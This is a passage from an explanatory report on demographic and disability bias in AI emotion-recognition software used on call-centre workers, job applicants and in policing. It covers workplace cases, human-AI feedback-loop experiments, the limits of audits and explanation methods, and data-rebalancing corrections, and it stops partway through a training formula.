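A job applicant may receive one score, while a call-centre worker may receive hundreds a month. The journalist Lisa Bannon reports that Cox Communications and Teleperformance measure their call-centre agents' empathy with AI and use the scores in performance reviews.

Some software also corrects workers during calls. *AB 1883* (2026), from the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter from the state's labour federation about a tool that monitored call-centre workers at the insurers MetLife and Humana. The tool checked whether workers sounded happy and receptive, and sent supervisors a report on which of them had received the most suggestions. This is an opponent's account, since the federation supported a bill to restrict such tools. The federation warns that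 the software may misunderstand how people from different cultures express themselves.

Counting suggestions magnifies bias in the same way as averaging. Suppose the software prompts workers in group A on 5% of calls and those in group B on 8.9%, as in the earlier example. Over 500 calls, a typical worker in A will receive 25 suggestions and a typical worker in B about 45. If a supervisor compares one worker from each group, the one from B will have more suggestions about 99% of the time.

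The clearest individual account appears in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health-care company, blames her hoarse voice for her difficulties with software that rates empathy. Her account is a complaint about a score and does not describe punishment or lost pay.

The complaint is technically plausible. Anger tends to make a voice harsher, and software that measures roughness could mistake hoarseness for harshness. The error would recur on every call. If hoarseness lowered each of Pillion's empathy scores by 0.3 standard deviations, averaging 25 calls a month would affect her as it would a member of group B, even if she belonged to no group an auditor would think to test.

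In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), other Kaiser employees who work as call-centre nurses say that in summer 2024 the company began testing an AI tool that rated empathy and tone in the voices of nurses and patients. One nurse said the AI "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses circulated a petition, and the test ended that November, although union representatives heard that managers might bring the program back. Nothing links this tool to the one Pillion described. Debru Carthan, a Kaiser employee on a union committee that discusses AI, worried that the tool could discriminate against nurses from different cultures. This too is an untested concern, since she did not compare scores between groups.

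Kaiser declined to answer The Markup's questions about the tool but said that its call-centre tools support quality checks and have human review. Human review might catch an obvious mistake in one call, but a reviewer would have to compare many workers' scores to find a small bias.

### Acting for the software

People who know that software is scoring them may try to sound or look in ways they think will score well. According to Scientific American, AI interviews have become so common in South Korea that job coaches often make clients practise them. Call-centre software puts the same pressure on workers when it prompts them to sound happier during a call.

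One Kaiser nurse told The Markup that she used to help patients with humour but no longer feels comfortable doing so, because calls are recorded and joking is not part of the script. She also held back from comforting a woman with a terminal diagnosis, for fear that a longer call would lower her monthly performance score. She was reacting to monitoring in general, not specifically to a score for empathy, but her account suggests that a system meant to encourage warmth could make a worker less willing to depart from the script to show it.

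The Markup also cites a 2023 survey of call-centre workers in four countries. Where employers used AI to manage or monitor them, workers had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained by the job. Nearly half of respondents said AI tools made their work more stressful. The survey cannot show that the monitoring caused the exhaustion, because employers may monitor the most stressful jobs most closely. It also does not separate emotion scoring from other kinds of monitoring.

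If a voice-scoring system is biased, some workers have to put in more effort than others to score well. A worker whose ordinary voice scores high can concentrate on the caller, while one whose voice scores low has to add warmth that the caller may find false, or accept the lower score. If the added warmth raises the score, the system is still biased. Scores may become equal across groups only because one group is doing extra work, and an auditor who looked only at the scores would find nothing wrong.

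### Disability

For some disabled people, the shift may be much larger than 0.3 standard deviations, because their condition affects the signals that the software measures.

Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement and makes speech quieter and flatter. A face system may therefore label a cheerful person neutral or sad, and a voice system may rate their speech as lacking energy. Facial palsy weakens muscles on one side of the face, so a smile may raise only one corner of the mouth. Psychologists who follow Ekman associate a one-sided lip movement with contempt, and a system trained on that convention could label the smile contemptuous. Autistic people may use fewer or different facial expressions, speak with unusual intonation, or avoid eye contact. Baker's suit lists eye contact among the things that HireVue's software analysed. A stutter adds pauses, and a condition that slurs speech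 also tends to slow it, so a voice system that associates slow speech with sadness could wrongly label either speaker sad.

These stated risks follow from how the systems work. The size of each error would depend on the product and the person, since none of these conditions affects everyone the same way.

Ordinary audits are poorly suited to finding such errors. Suppose a condition raises a person's anger score by 1.5 standard deviations. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of other people's recordings would wrongly flag 44% of that person's. If 1% of the workforce had the condition, the overall false-anger rate would rise only from 5% to 5.4%, which a company would probably not notice.

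The most detailed complaint about disability concerns speech recognition, not emotion recognition. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) was filed on behalf of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent and worked for the financial software company Intuit. It alleges that Intuit denied her a promotion after an automated HireVue interview that lacked subtitles for some of the spoken content, and that the company did not provide the human captioning she had requested. She later received feedback telling her to "practice active listening".

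An earlier episode in the complaint shows more clearly how a wrong score can change someone's job. Intuit used software to measure how closely its tax advisers followed a script on the phone. D.K. and her manager concluded that the software did not recognise some of her words and was reporting that she had left the script. According to the complaint, supervisors told her that nothing could make the measure more accurate, and the company moved her from phone calls to text chat, although customers had rated her well. She still received bonuses. The complaint therefore alleges that the company knew about the error and changed her duties instead of the software. An employer could respond the same way to a low empathy score.

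Affect recognition can also help disabled people when a mistake does little harm. Scientific American describes how the roboticist Ayanna Howard uses a modified version of Microsoft's expression software in robots that teach social behaviour to children with autism. If the robot detects an angry expression, it moves in a way meant to calm the situation, so a false detection only makes it gentler than it needs to be.

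### Classrooms, borders and policing

Scientific American also reports that organisations are using or testing related systems to watch for boredom or disruption in classrooms and for threats at border checkpoints. The harms from these uses are stated as risks, not as documented outcomes.

A classroom system could score the same pupil in every lesson for a year. Averaging those scores would reduce random errors but not consistent ones, so a pupil who looks down to concentrate, or whose resting face the system classifies as bored, could build up a record of inattention that no single lesson would support. The record might then influence a teacher who already expects trouble from that pupil.

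Very few travellers at a border intend harm, so most of the people a screening system stops are likely to be innocent. Suppose 100,000 travellers from each of two groups pass through, one in each group intends harm, and the threshold flags 0.1% of group A. If the system's scores for group B are shifted upward by 0.3 standard deviations, it will stop about 100 people from A and 264 from B. At least 362 of those 364 people are innocent, and most of them belong to group B. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of innocent people stopped, but group B would make up a larger share of those who still were.

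Police could act on a false "angry" label before anyone has time to question it. Rhue told Scientific American that it is dangerous to let a system decide that someone has a threatening demeanour. Fear of the police may change a person's face and voice, and a system could mislabel that fear as anger.

The table sets out how far the evidence goes in each case.

| Case | What the software judged | What followed | Grade |
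|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and CVS | Face and voice, allegedly | He did not get the job | Complaint, tentatively settled |
| Pillion at Kaiser | Empathy | Difficulty with her scores | Complaint |
| Kaiser's 2024 trial | Empathy and tone | Nurses objected and the trial ended | Complaint about wrong grades; stated risk of cultural bias |
| MetLife and Humana | Tone | Reports to supervisors | Stated risk of cultural bias |
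| D.K. and Intuit | Words, not emotion | No promotion; moved off phone calls | Complaint |
| Classrooms, borders and policing | Attention, threat or anger | Possible discipline, searches or force | Stated risk |

### How people learn a system's bias

Having a person make the final decision protects people from a biased score only if that person's judgement stays independent of the system's. Companies often cite this human review in response to concerns about bias.

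In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested what happens when people and a model learn from each other. First, 50 participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Each face was a blend of a sad and a happy expression, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" for 53% of all sets.

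The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements. It labelled 65% of new sets "more sad". When they trained the same network on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the human judgements.

Inconsistent labels explain why the bias grew. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. They also trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it called every set "more sad". A network that finds no pattern in the faces matches the most labels by always giving the more common answer. The same thing happens when a classifier uses gender to settle ambiguous expressions.

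A new group of 50 people first judged sets of faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of 300 more sets, they then gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Their initial answers gradually moved towards the network's. On average, 56.3% of these initial answers were "more sad", rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials.

Other groups received advice from people, or received a false description of where the advice came from.

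| Source of the advice | What participants were told | Answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points, not significant |

Participants were much more willing to change an answer when they believed the advice came from AI, even when it came from people. But the lasting change in their own judgement was largest when the advice really did come from the AI, which was more biased than the people.

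The participants and the network were biased towards sadness in general, not by race, so the experiment does not show that people would learn to see more anger in one racial group. Another experiment in the same paper involved race and gender, but not emotion. Participants saw images of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, most of which showed white men, and then became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager.

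The result casts doubt on the safeguard of having supervisors make their own judgement before they see the score, because participants did this on every trial and their judgement still shifted. They may not have noticed the shift. In a separate task with moving dots, people thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. The accurate algorithm did improve their judgement, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, so these findings are not a reason to ignore software.

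The effect could be weaker for supervisors than for the experiment's participants, who saw each set of faces for half a second. Supervisors know their staff, can ask what happened on a call, and sometimes learn that a score was wrong. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, a study closer to the workplace, showed people biased AI estimates of another person's emotions, and their own impressions of that person shifted to match.

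Feedback can increase or reduce a bias. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) examined loops in which models pass material to one another without human involvement. The gap between how often the models recognised happiness in women and in men widened from 1.9 to 6.5 percentage points on one dataset, RAF-DB, but narrowed from 11.0 to 4.9 on another, PHASE. The models also became much worse at the task on RAF-DB, where recognition fell from more than 80% to about half.

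### Are human judges any better?

Vendors argue that critics compare their software with an ideal judge who does not exist. Managers have moods and favourites, and the experiments on perceived anger show that race can change the emotion people see in a face. Gray turned to software because he felt that hiring decisions at Airtame often depended on whether someone liked the applicant. HireVue says it is committed to making its processes "significantly more objective than traditional methods", and has described its score as decision support for recruiters, who also see other information.

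Human supervision of calls is also limited. NICE Systems' *Brightens the Pharmacy Experience for Customers and Staff*, a vendor's case study, describes a Kaiser pharmacy call centre where reviewers could check only two calls per agent per month, using a subjective form with 17 questions. The centre had about 300 agents and 2.5 million contacts a year, or roughly 700 per agent per month, but an agent could get a poor review because of two unlucky calls.

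Scoring every call would solve that problem but could create another. Suppose a human reviewer and a program have the same bias of 0.3 standard deviations against group B, and agents' scores otherwise differ only by noise. If each flags the worst 5% of group A, the human reviewer will flag about 11% of group B after hearing two calls per agent, while the program will flag almost everyone in group B after scoring 700. Hearing only two calls makes the human reviewer less reliable about individuals, but also less consistent in discriminating against a group. At that scale, software would have to be considerably less biased than people to treat the groups as equally as they do.

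A shared system can also repeat its mistakes across employers. If five interviewers independently reject a good applicant 10% of the time, the chance that all five do so is 0.001%. If five employers use the same model with the same threshold and the same 10% error rate, the chance that all five reject the applicant could be as high as 10%. In practice vendors adapt their models to different jobs, which would lower that figure. Vendors can fairly reply that one model is easier to test and repair than thousands of managers, but this helps only if someone tests the model and the vendor acts on the results.

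Software is sometimes clearly more biased than people, so evidence of human bias does not show that software is less biased. In a 2020 study described in Scientific American, Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues judged that 86% of the men and 91% of the women in a set of photographs of US Congress members were smiling. Google's service applied the label "smile" to fewer than 25% of the men and more than 90% of the women. The gap between men and women was 5 points in the human judgments and more than 65 points in Google's labels.

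A fair comparison would give the same interviews or calls to experienced people working alone, to the software alone, and to people who can see the software's scores. Each method would select the same share of candidates, so that none looked fairer just by being more lenient. The researchers would compare gaps in error rates between demographic groups, using an outcome that neither the software nor the reviewers had influenced, such as sales or customer problems solved. An employer would also have to hire some applicants each method had rejected, to learn which rejections were mistakes. The test of people who use the scores should run for months, since Glickman and Sharot's participants became more biased with practice.

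A study comparing the software with human reviewers would have to be large. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 5% of group A and 9% of group B, while the software wrongly flags 5% and 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap between groups is 3 points smaller with the software, researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group for each method, none of whom deserved a flag. They would need fewer if the reviewers and the software assessed the same recordings. A vendor with millions of interviews has enough recordings to run most of this comparison, but only its customers can find out how the rejected applicants would have done.

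## Why the bias is hard to detect and contest

People affected by a biased score, and those who might investigate it, usually lack the information they need to detect and contest the error, a problem called opacity. Companies keep some of this information secret, some was never recorded, and some is available but hard to interpret. If companies published what they know, that would solve only the first of these problems.

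| Who | What they usually have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Person scored | The final decision | The score, and often the knowledge that software produced one |
| Employer or other customer | Scores | Error rates for each group |
| Outside auditor | Outputs for chosen photographs or recordings | Training data, network weights, demographic records |
| Developer | The network and its training labels | A trustworthy record of what people felt |

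### Scores that people never see

A rejected applicant rarely sees the score behind the decision and may not know that software scored the interview. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools in general, is meant to prevent this. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must notify candidates and publish a yearly independent bias audit of the tool.

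The New York state comptroller examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025 and concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, which often left applicants unaware of it, according to a comptroller's newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Complaints cannot make up for this weak enforcement, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know was used.

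Shoppers may not know that software is reading their emotions. In 2022, Amazon charged large customers less than a tenth of a cent to analyse an image. *Comments of the Knowing Machines Research Project* (Dincer and Crawford, 2022), submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission, reported that Amazon's website suggested stores could track shoppers' emotions over time and across locations. If a guard watches a shopper more closely because of an anger score, the shopper gets no notice, such as a rejection letter, and has no reason to suspect that software was involved.

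A lack of reported harm is weak evidence that no harm occurred. The AI Incident Database lists an incident based on Rhue's audit of face systems. The two reports on it are her paper and an article about the paper, and neither comes from a person the software scored.

### Why a single emotion score is hard to disprove

Suppose face recognition software in a shop matches a customer to a photograph of a known shoplifter. She can show identification or prove she was elsewhere on the day of the theft. The question of whether she is the person in the photograph has a definite answer, and strangers can check it without taking her word for it.

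Suppose interview software gives an applicant an anger score of 0.62, and he says he was only concentrating. No document records what he felt, and he has an obvious reason to deny that he was angry. Other people who watch the recording may also see anger in his lowered brow, and may share the bias of the annotators who labelled the training data. The vendor can reply that the score describes only how his face looked. AWS and Hume AI warn customers that their scores do not measure what a person feels, so proof that the applicant was calm would not show that such a product had failed.

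Suppose a system gives an applicant's face a score of 0.62 for "angry." If the system is well calibrated, about 62 of every 100 faces with that score are labeled "angry" and the other 38 are not. The applicant may be one of the 38, so no one can tell from his case alone whether the system is faulty or works as its maker describes.

Bias is even harder for one person to prove, because he would have to show that he would have scored differently as a member of another group. If bias pushed his score just over the threshold, he could not tell from his own record and would need other people's scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, he would need one score from each of about 175 people per group.

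### What employers do not know

A large employer may have that many scores and know the race, gender and age of the people scored. It can then compare the average scores of each group. A difference is a reason to investigate, but it is not an error rate. The employer does not know who was angry, so it can't tell whether the software misread one group or the groups behaved differently.

A vendor's overall accuracy figure can be high even if the system is biased, because a high error rate in a small group barely lowers it. Buyers could refuse to sign a contract until the vendor provides error rates for each group. Once an employer has bought the system, it has less reason to ask for them, because a written record of unequal errors could help a job applicant who sues.

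### What outside auditors lack

Without the training data and the network's weights, auditors can't tell whether a gap between demographic groups comes from biased labels, skewed training images or the shape of people's faces at rest. Vendors that sell only to employers may give outsiders no way to submit a recording.

Products also change or disappear. Microsoft withdrew its emotion service from general users in 2022, so researchers who want to repeat Rhue's test can no longer buy the service she used. Microsoft kept the technology in Seeing AI, an app that describes surroundings to people with impaired vision. Dincer and Crawford also describe a 2021 internal review at Google. Google decided not to detect additional emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings, but it kept the four it already offered. Outsiders learned of this reasoning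 from a press report.

An auditor must also know which group each person belongs to. *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases*, a review of 130 datasets, found that demographic information was scarce and inconsistently reported, and that information about annotators was lacking. Without demographic records, auditors cannot use Ogunnubi and colleagues' proposed measure of voice bias, which requires each speaker's sex, age, race and ethnicity as well as the model's full scores.

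Auditors who lack demographic records can estimate demographics from the images, but the method they use can change the result. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) ran one network on 2,864 AffectNet photographs and sorted the people by skin tone in two ways. The usual measure, the Individual Typology Angle, uses the skin's lightness and how yellow or blue it is. The alternative uses lightness and hue, which also accounts for redness.

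The choice of skin-tone measure changed which photographs counted as showing dark skin. Among the photographs that the usual measure put in that group, the network recognised 14% of angry faces and 56% of surprised faces. With the alternative measure, it recognised 67% of angry faces and 20% of surprised faces. The largest gap in average recall between skin-tone groups was 9.1 percentage points by one measure and 10.6 by the other.

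Cabanas and colleagues argue that the alternative measure sorts dark skin more accurately and so reveals bias that the usual measure misses. They may be right, but the alternative placed only 52 people in the dark-skinned group. That is an average of six or seven faces for each of the eight emotions, so one face can change recall for an emotion by about 15 points.

### How many faces an audit needs

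The number of faces an audit needs depends mainly on the size of the gap it is looking for. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, in a test at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs approximately

faces per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For error rates of 10% and 15%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 faces per group.

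| Error rates in the two groups | Faces needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 |
| 3% and 6% | About 750 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |

To test how often a system misses anger, an auditor needs 680 angry faces per group, and other faces don't count toward that number. If one photograph in 20 shows anger, the auditor must collect about 13,600 photographs of each group to find that many. The formula also assumes that each face belongs to a different person.

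Testing combinations of demographic categories requires many more faces. Five racial groups, two genders and three age bands make 30 combinations, which need about 20,400 relevant faces. Comparing one combination with each of the other 29 also raises the risk of false alarms. If the system had no bias and the tests were independent, an auditor using a 5% significance level would have a 77% chance of finding at least one gap by chance. A standard correction, which divides the 5% level by 29, brings that risk below 5% but raises the requirement to about 1,375 faces per combination, or just over 41,000 in all.

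Existing collections are much smaller. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, looked for labelled photographs of people aged 60 or over, taken in controlled conditions. They found one suitable dataset, FACES, with 114 images of older people for each expression. They rejected another because it had only 12 angry older faces and none showing fear or disgust. Even with 500 adult faces for comparison, a test with 114 older faces can reliably detect only a large gap, such as 10% against 21%.

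### Who notices skewed training data

Publishing training images would let more people look for bias, but they may not recognise it. Chen, Sundar and Jang (2025) tested this in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, using three online experiments with 769 participants in total. They built 12 versions of a prototype that supposedly recognised facial expressions and asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

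Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the designs. In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces under both labels. Most participants in these two experiments were white. For the third, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and used five sets of training images:

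- happy white faces and sad Black faces
- happy Black faces and sad white faces
- only white faces
- only Black faces
- faces with no link between race and emotion

Across the three experiments, most participants said they noticed no bias. They generally suspected it only when they saw the system perform unequally, for example by classifying white people's expressions correctly and Black people's wrongly. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice the bias in the training data, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

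To notice the bias, participants had to see that race and emotion were linked and understand that a network could learn this link. Sundar believes that people did not see the link. Some may instead have seen that all the sad faces were Black without knowing why it mattered. Either way, showing people the images did not warn them effectively.

The system's unequal performance alerted participants to the bias because the experiment let them compare its results for Black and white faces. A real applicant sees at most one result, so they can't make that comparison. The participants were members of the public who relied on their impressions, but developers can count the faces under each label.

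An earlier experiment suggests that some information about training data can falsely reassure people. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data*, showed 430 people a prototype called Emotion Reader AI. They told participants it had learned from nearly 10,000 images labelled by volunteers, and showed them a sample with either accurate or inaccurate labels. Accurate labels made the training data seem more credible, which increased trust in the system, but not when participants then saw it perform with racial bias. Accurately labelled training images can still be skewed, so buyers should ask about both the labels and the mix of images.

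Demographic statistics may help users notice bias better than pictures do. Chen and Sundar cite a study by Anik and Bunt in which information about the demographics of the training data helped users identify bias.

### What heat maps show about a face model

A developer can inspect the network itself. One popular tool is a heat map, which colours the parts of a photograph that most influenced the score. To make one, a program can cover small patches of the image one at a time and calculate

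importance of a patch = score for the original image − score with the patch covered

Other methods use the network's gradients, which indicate how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained three types of network on AffectNet and compared their heat maps for children, adults and people aged 60 or over. All three networks were much worse at recognising neutral expressions in the oldest group and often called those faces sad or angry. But the heat maps differed relatively little between age groups. For neutral, sad and angry faces, the maps mainly highlighted the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the lips.

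The researchers suggest that the networks confused wrinkles with expressions. A heat map cannot confirm this, because it would highlight the forehead whether the network had detected a frown or a wrinkle.

The researchers then retrained the networks to give rare age groups more weight. In the best version, recognition of older faces improved most for neutral expressions, yet the heat maps for "neutral" stayed largely the same. The researchers argue that changes in the heat maps help explain the improvement. That may be true for sadness, where the maps did change, but not for neutral expressions.

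Cabanas and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps estimating which parts of an image influenced a network's decision. They saw more scattered maps for dark-skinned people. But they showed only a few examples, and the maps for misclassified lighter-skinned people were also scattered, so the scatter may be related to errors in general rather than to dark skin. They also describe Grad-CAM as coarse and say it may not capture how the network really reaches a decision.

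A network can also produce more convincing heat maps without becoming much more accurate. *Spatial Action Unit Cues for Interpretable Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) trained networks to focus on the parts of the face where the relevant action units occur. With Grad-CAM on RAF-DB, the match between the heat maps and those areas rose from 0.55 to 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match, while accuracy rose only from 88.39% to 88.85%. A vendor could show a buyer a heat map centred on the mouth and brows, and the buyer would still not know how often the system makes errors for each demographic group.

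The most direct test of whether explanations expose hidden shortcuts comes from outside emotion recognition. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on irrelevant cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays and photographs of dogs. Heat maps could reveal the tag when the researchers knew to look for it, but they were unreliable for the blur. They also highlighted the tag for networks that did not rely on it.

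In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who did not know about the irrelevant cue gave the defective classifier a median rating of 3 when shown any of the three types of explanation, and 4 when shown none. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who knew about the cue, only those using a method that measures a network's reliance on a named concept rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

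Gender and skin tone affect the whole face, so they are probably more like the blur than the tag. A developer who suspects that a network relies on them will learn more by changing the suspected cue and measuring how the score changes. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that automates this approach. The agent lists possible biases, including demographic ones, tests them on images and revises the list after each experiment. The results depend on whether the images differ only in the intended way.

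### What explanations show about a voice model

For a voice model, the heat map usually covers a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy at each pitch over time, which few applicants or managers can read. Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) point out in *Beyond saliency* that the map shows where the important sound is but not which quality of the voice mattered. They therefore selected the five most influential 0.15-second segments of each recording and measured properties such as loudness and pitch.

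In recordings the network classified correctly, the influential segments were much louder for angry speech (2.03 sones, a unit of perceived loudness) than for sad speech (0.19 sones), as theories of vocal emotion predict. But the influential segments of angry recordings were about 2.6 semitones lower in pitch than the recordings as a whole, although anger usually raises pitch.

An anger score would be easier to contest if it came with the explanation that the speaker was loud rather than with a coloured spectrogram. An employee could answer that she has a hearing loss or that her microphone was close. But the explanation would not show whether the software had allowed for her usual voice. Loudness fits the theory that angry people speak loudly, so a biased score can look reasonable even when the speaker is usually loud.

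Explanations of voice models also vary between training runs. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained wav2vec 2.0 nine times on the same data for each of several tasks, changing only the random starting point. The resulting models were at least 99% accurate and almost always agreed on the answer. The researchers then marked the most influential 20% of each recording and calculated, for each pair of models,

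agreement = share of the marked parts that both models have in common

Two random selections would overlap by about 20%. For most tasks, selections made by even the most consistent of four standard explanation methods overlapped by no more than 50%. Agreement was acceptable only when the task depended on particular words and the researchers removed whole words at a time.

Shen and colleagues attribute the poor results for identifying a speaker or a speaker's gender to clues that are spread over the whole utterance. They did not test emotion recognition, but tone of voice is also spread over the whole utterance, so two equally accurate emotion models could give an employee different reasons for the same score.

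Even a perfect explanation of how a network produces its scores would not show whether a score was wrong. A developer might learn for certain that the network gives men higher anger scores because of their heavier brows, but would usually still have only the annotators' labels to check those scores against.

### Audits by vendors, by outcomes and by outsiders

HireVue commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which could consult people inside the company and found the problem with short answers described earlier. But ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only ready-made assessments for campus and early-career hires. HireVue nevertheless said the audit showed that its software was not biased, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

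In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), Zuloaga defended the narrow scope of ORCAA's audit. She said HireVue had been open to any type of audit, and ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case to make the discussion concrete. HireVue added that it had published the report and stated its scope in the press release. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the bias-monitoring company Arthur, objected that HireVue was turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing.

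A narrow audit is reasonable because one product is easier to examine thoroughly than twenty, but its conclusion doesn't extend to products it did not cover. HireVue had already dropped visual analysis from new assessments by the time of the audit report, so the audit is weak evidence about the facial scoring that earlier applicants faced.

Another approach ignores emotion and looks at who gets through. Auditors calculate

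impact ratio = share of group B selected ÷ share of group A selected

In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates is a common warning sign. The test needs no emotion labels and measures an outcome that matters to applicants, but it can miss a biased emotion score. Suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply, and the employer selects 200 from group A and 180 from group B. The ratio is 0.90, so the test raises no warning. But if group B gave better answers, and the employer would have selected 170 from A and 210 from B without the emotion score, then group B lost 30 places because of the score.

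A low ratio in the final numbers also does not identify which hiring tool caused the gap. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* notes that algorithmic tools now exist for almost every stage of hiring, from finding candidates to analysing résumés and interviews.

Giving independent researchers access to these systems would address more of these problems. They would test the version customers use, choose their own recordings and publish whatever they found. With matched expressions from enough people, they could measure how much scores shift between demographic groups. If they could also see the training data and weights, they could look for the cause.

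| Approach | Who sets the scope | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-commissioned audit | Vendor and auditor | Faults in the product and in how the company uses it | Faults in products outside the agreed scope |
| Hiring-outcome test | Employer, auditor or regulator | Unequal selection | Biased scores that other parts of the process offset |
| Independent access | Researchers | Unequal scores for similar expressions | Errors about what people really felt |

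Vendors have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Training data and network designs are expensive to produce, and competitors could copy them. The recordings show applicants and employees who may not have agreed to let researchers watch them. Applicants who learned which expressions score well could perform them. A vendor may also fear that a gap between demographic groups in a small, poorly designed test will damage its reputation.

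These are good reasons not to publish the network and the recordings, but they do not justify withholding error rates. A table of false-anger rates for each group, with the number of people tested, would barely help a competitor copy the product and would not show an applicant how to score well. Researchers could study the recordings on the vendor's computers, without taking copies, if the people recorded had agreed.

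## Technical corrections and their limits

A developer who finds that a system makes more errors for one group can change the training data, the training method or how the system turns scores into decisions. Researchers have tested all three kinds of correction, mostly for gender bias, because few datasets record other attributes.

### Rebalancing the training data

The most direct correction is to collect more examples of the demographic groups missing under a given emotion label. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues advise developers to prioritize this over balancing the dataset as a whole.

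Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, measured how gender balance in training data affects emotion recognition from voices. In two English collections, MSP-Podcast and the acted CREMA-D, they made one gender up to 40 times as common as the other under each emotion, with men dominating the angry recordings and women the sad ones. On an unchanged set of test recordings, they compared true-positive rates, the share of recordings of each emotion that the model identifies correctly. With equal numbers of men and women in training, the gender gap was 0.08 on MSP-Podcast and 0.10 on CREMA-D. At 40 to 1, it was 0.21 and 0.31. Balanced data therefore prevented most but not all of the gap.

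A developer who cannot collect more recordings can reweight the existing ones, so that each recording from the rarer group counts for more in training. The developer can also downsample, discarding recordings from the larger group. Lin, Chou and colleagues compared these and 11 other methods on data skewed 20 to 1. The table shows some of the results for models built on WavLM, a pretrained speech model. The gap summarises the differences in true-positive rate across all emotions.

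| Method | Uses gender labels | F1, MSP-Podcast | Gap, MSP-Podcast | F1, CREMA-D | Gap, CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Reweighting | Yes | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Downsampling | Yes | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Training on the worst-served group | Yes | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
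| Learning from failure | No | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Low-variance regularisation | No | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Training on the worst-served group minimises the loss for whichever group has the highest. Similarly, ERM-MinMaxGAP penalises the gender gap in the language where it is largest. Low-variance regularisation makes the model's internal representations of recordings with the same emotion more alike.

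Reweighting narrowed the gap on both CREMA-D and MSP-Podcast. F1 did not fall on CREMA-D, but it fell by about a seventh on MSP-Podcast, which is more than the "minimal" drop that Lin, Chou and colleagues describe. The CREMA-D results are less certain than they look. One of the five test sets has only seven recordings of sad men, so a single recording can change the true-positive rate for that group by 14 percentage points.

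Reweighting by gender requires a record of each speaker's gender. "Learning from failure" tries to do without one by training two models together. The first, biased model learns the easiest patterns in the data, such as a link between male voices and anger. The main model then gives more weight to recordings that the biased model gets wrong. For each recording, training minimises

objective = W × L(main) + G

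W = L(biased) ÷ [L(biased) + L(main)]

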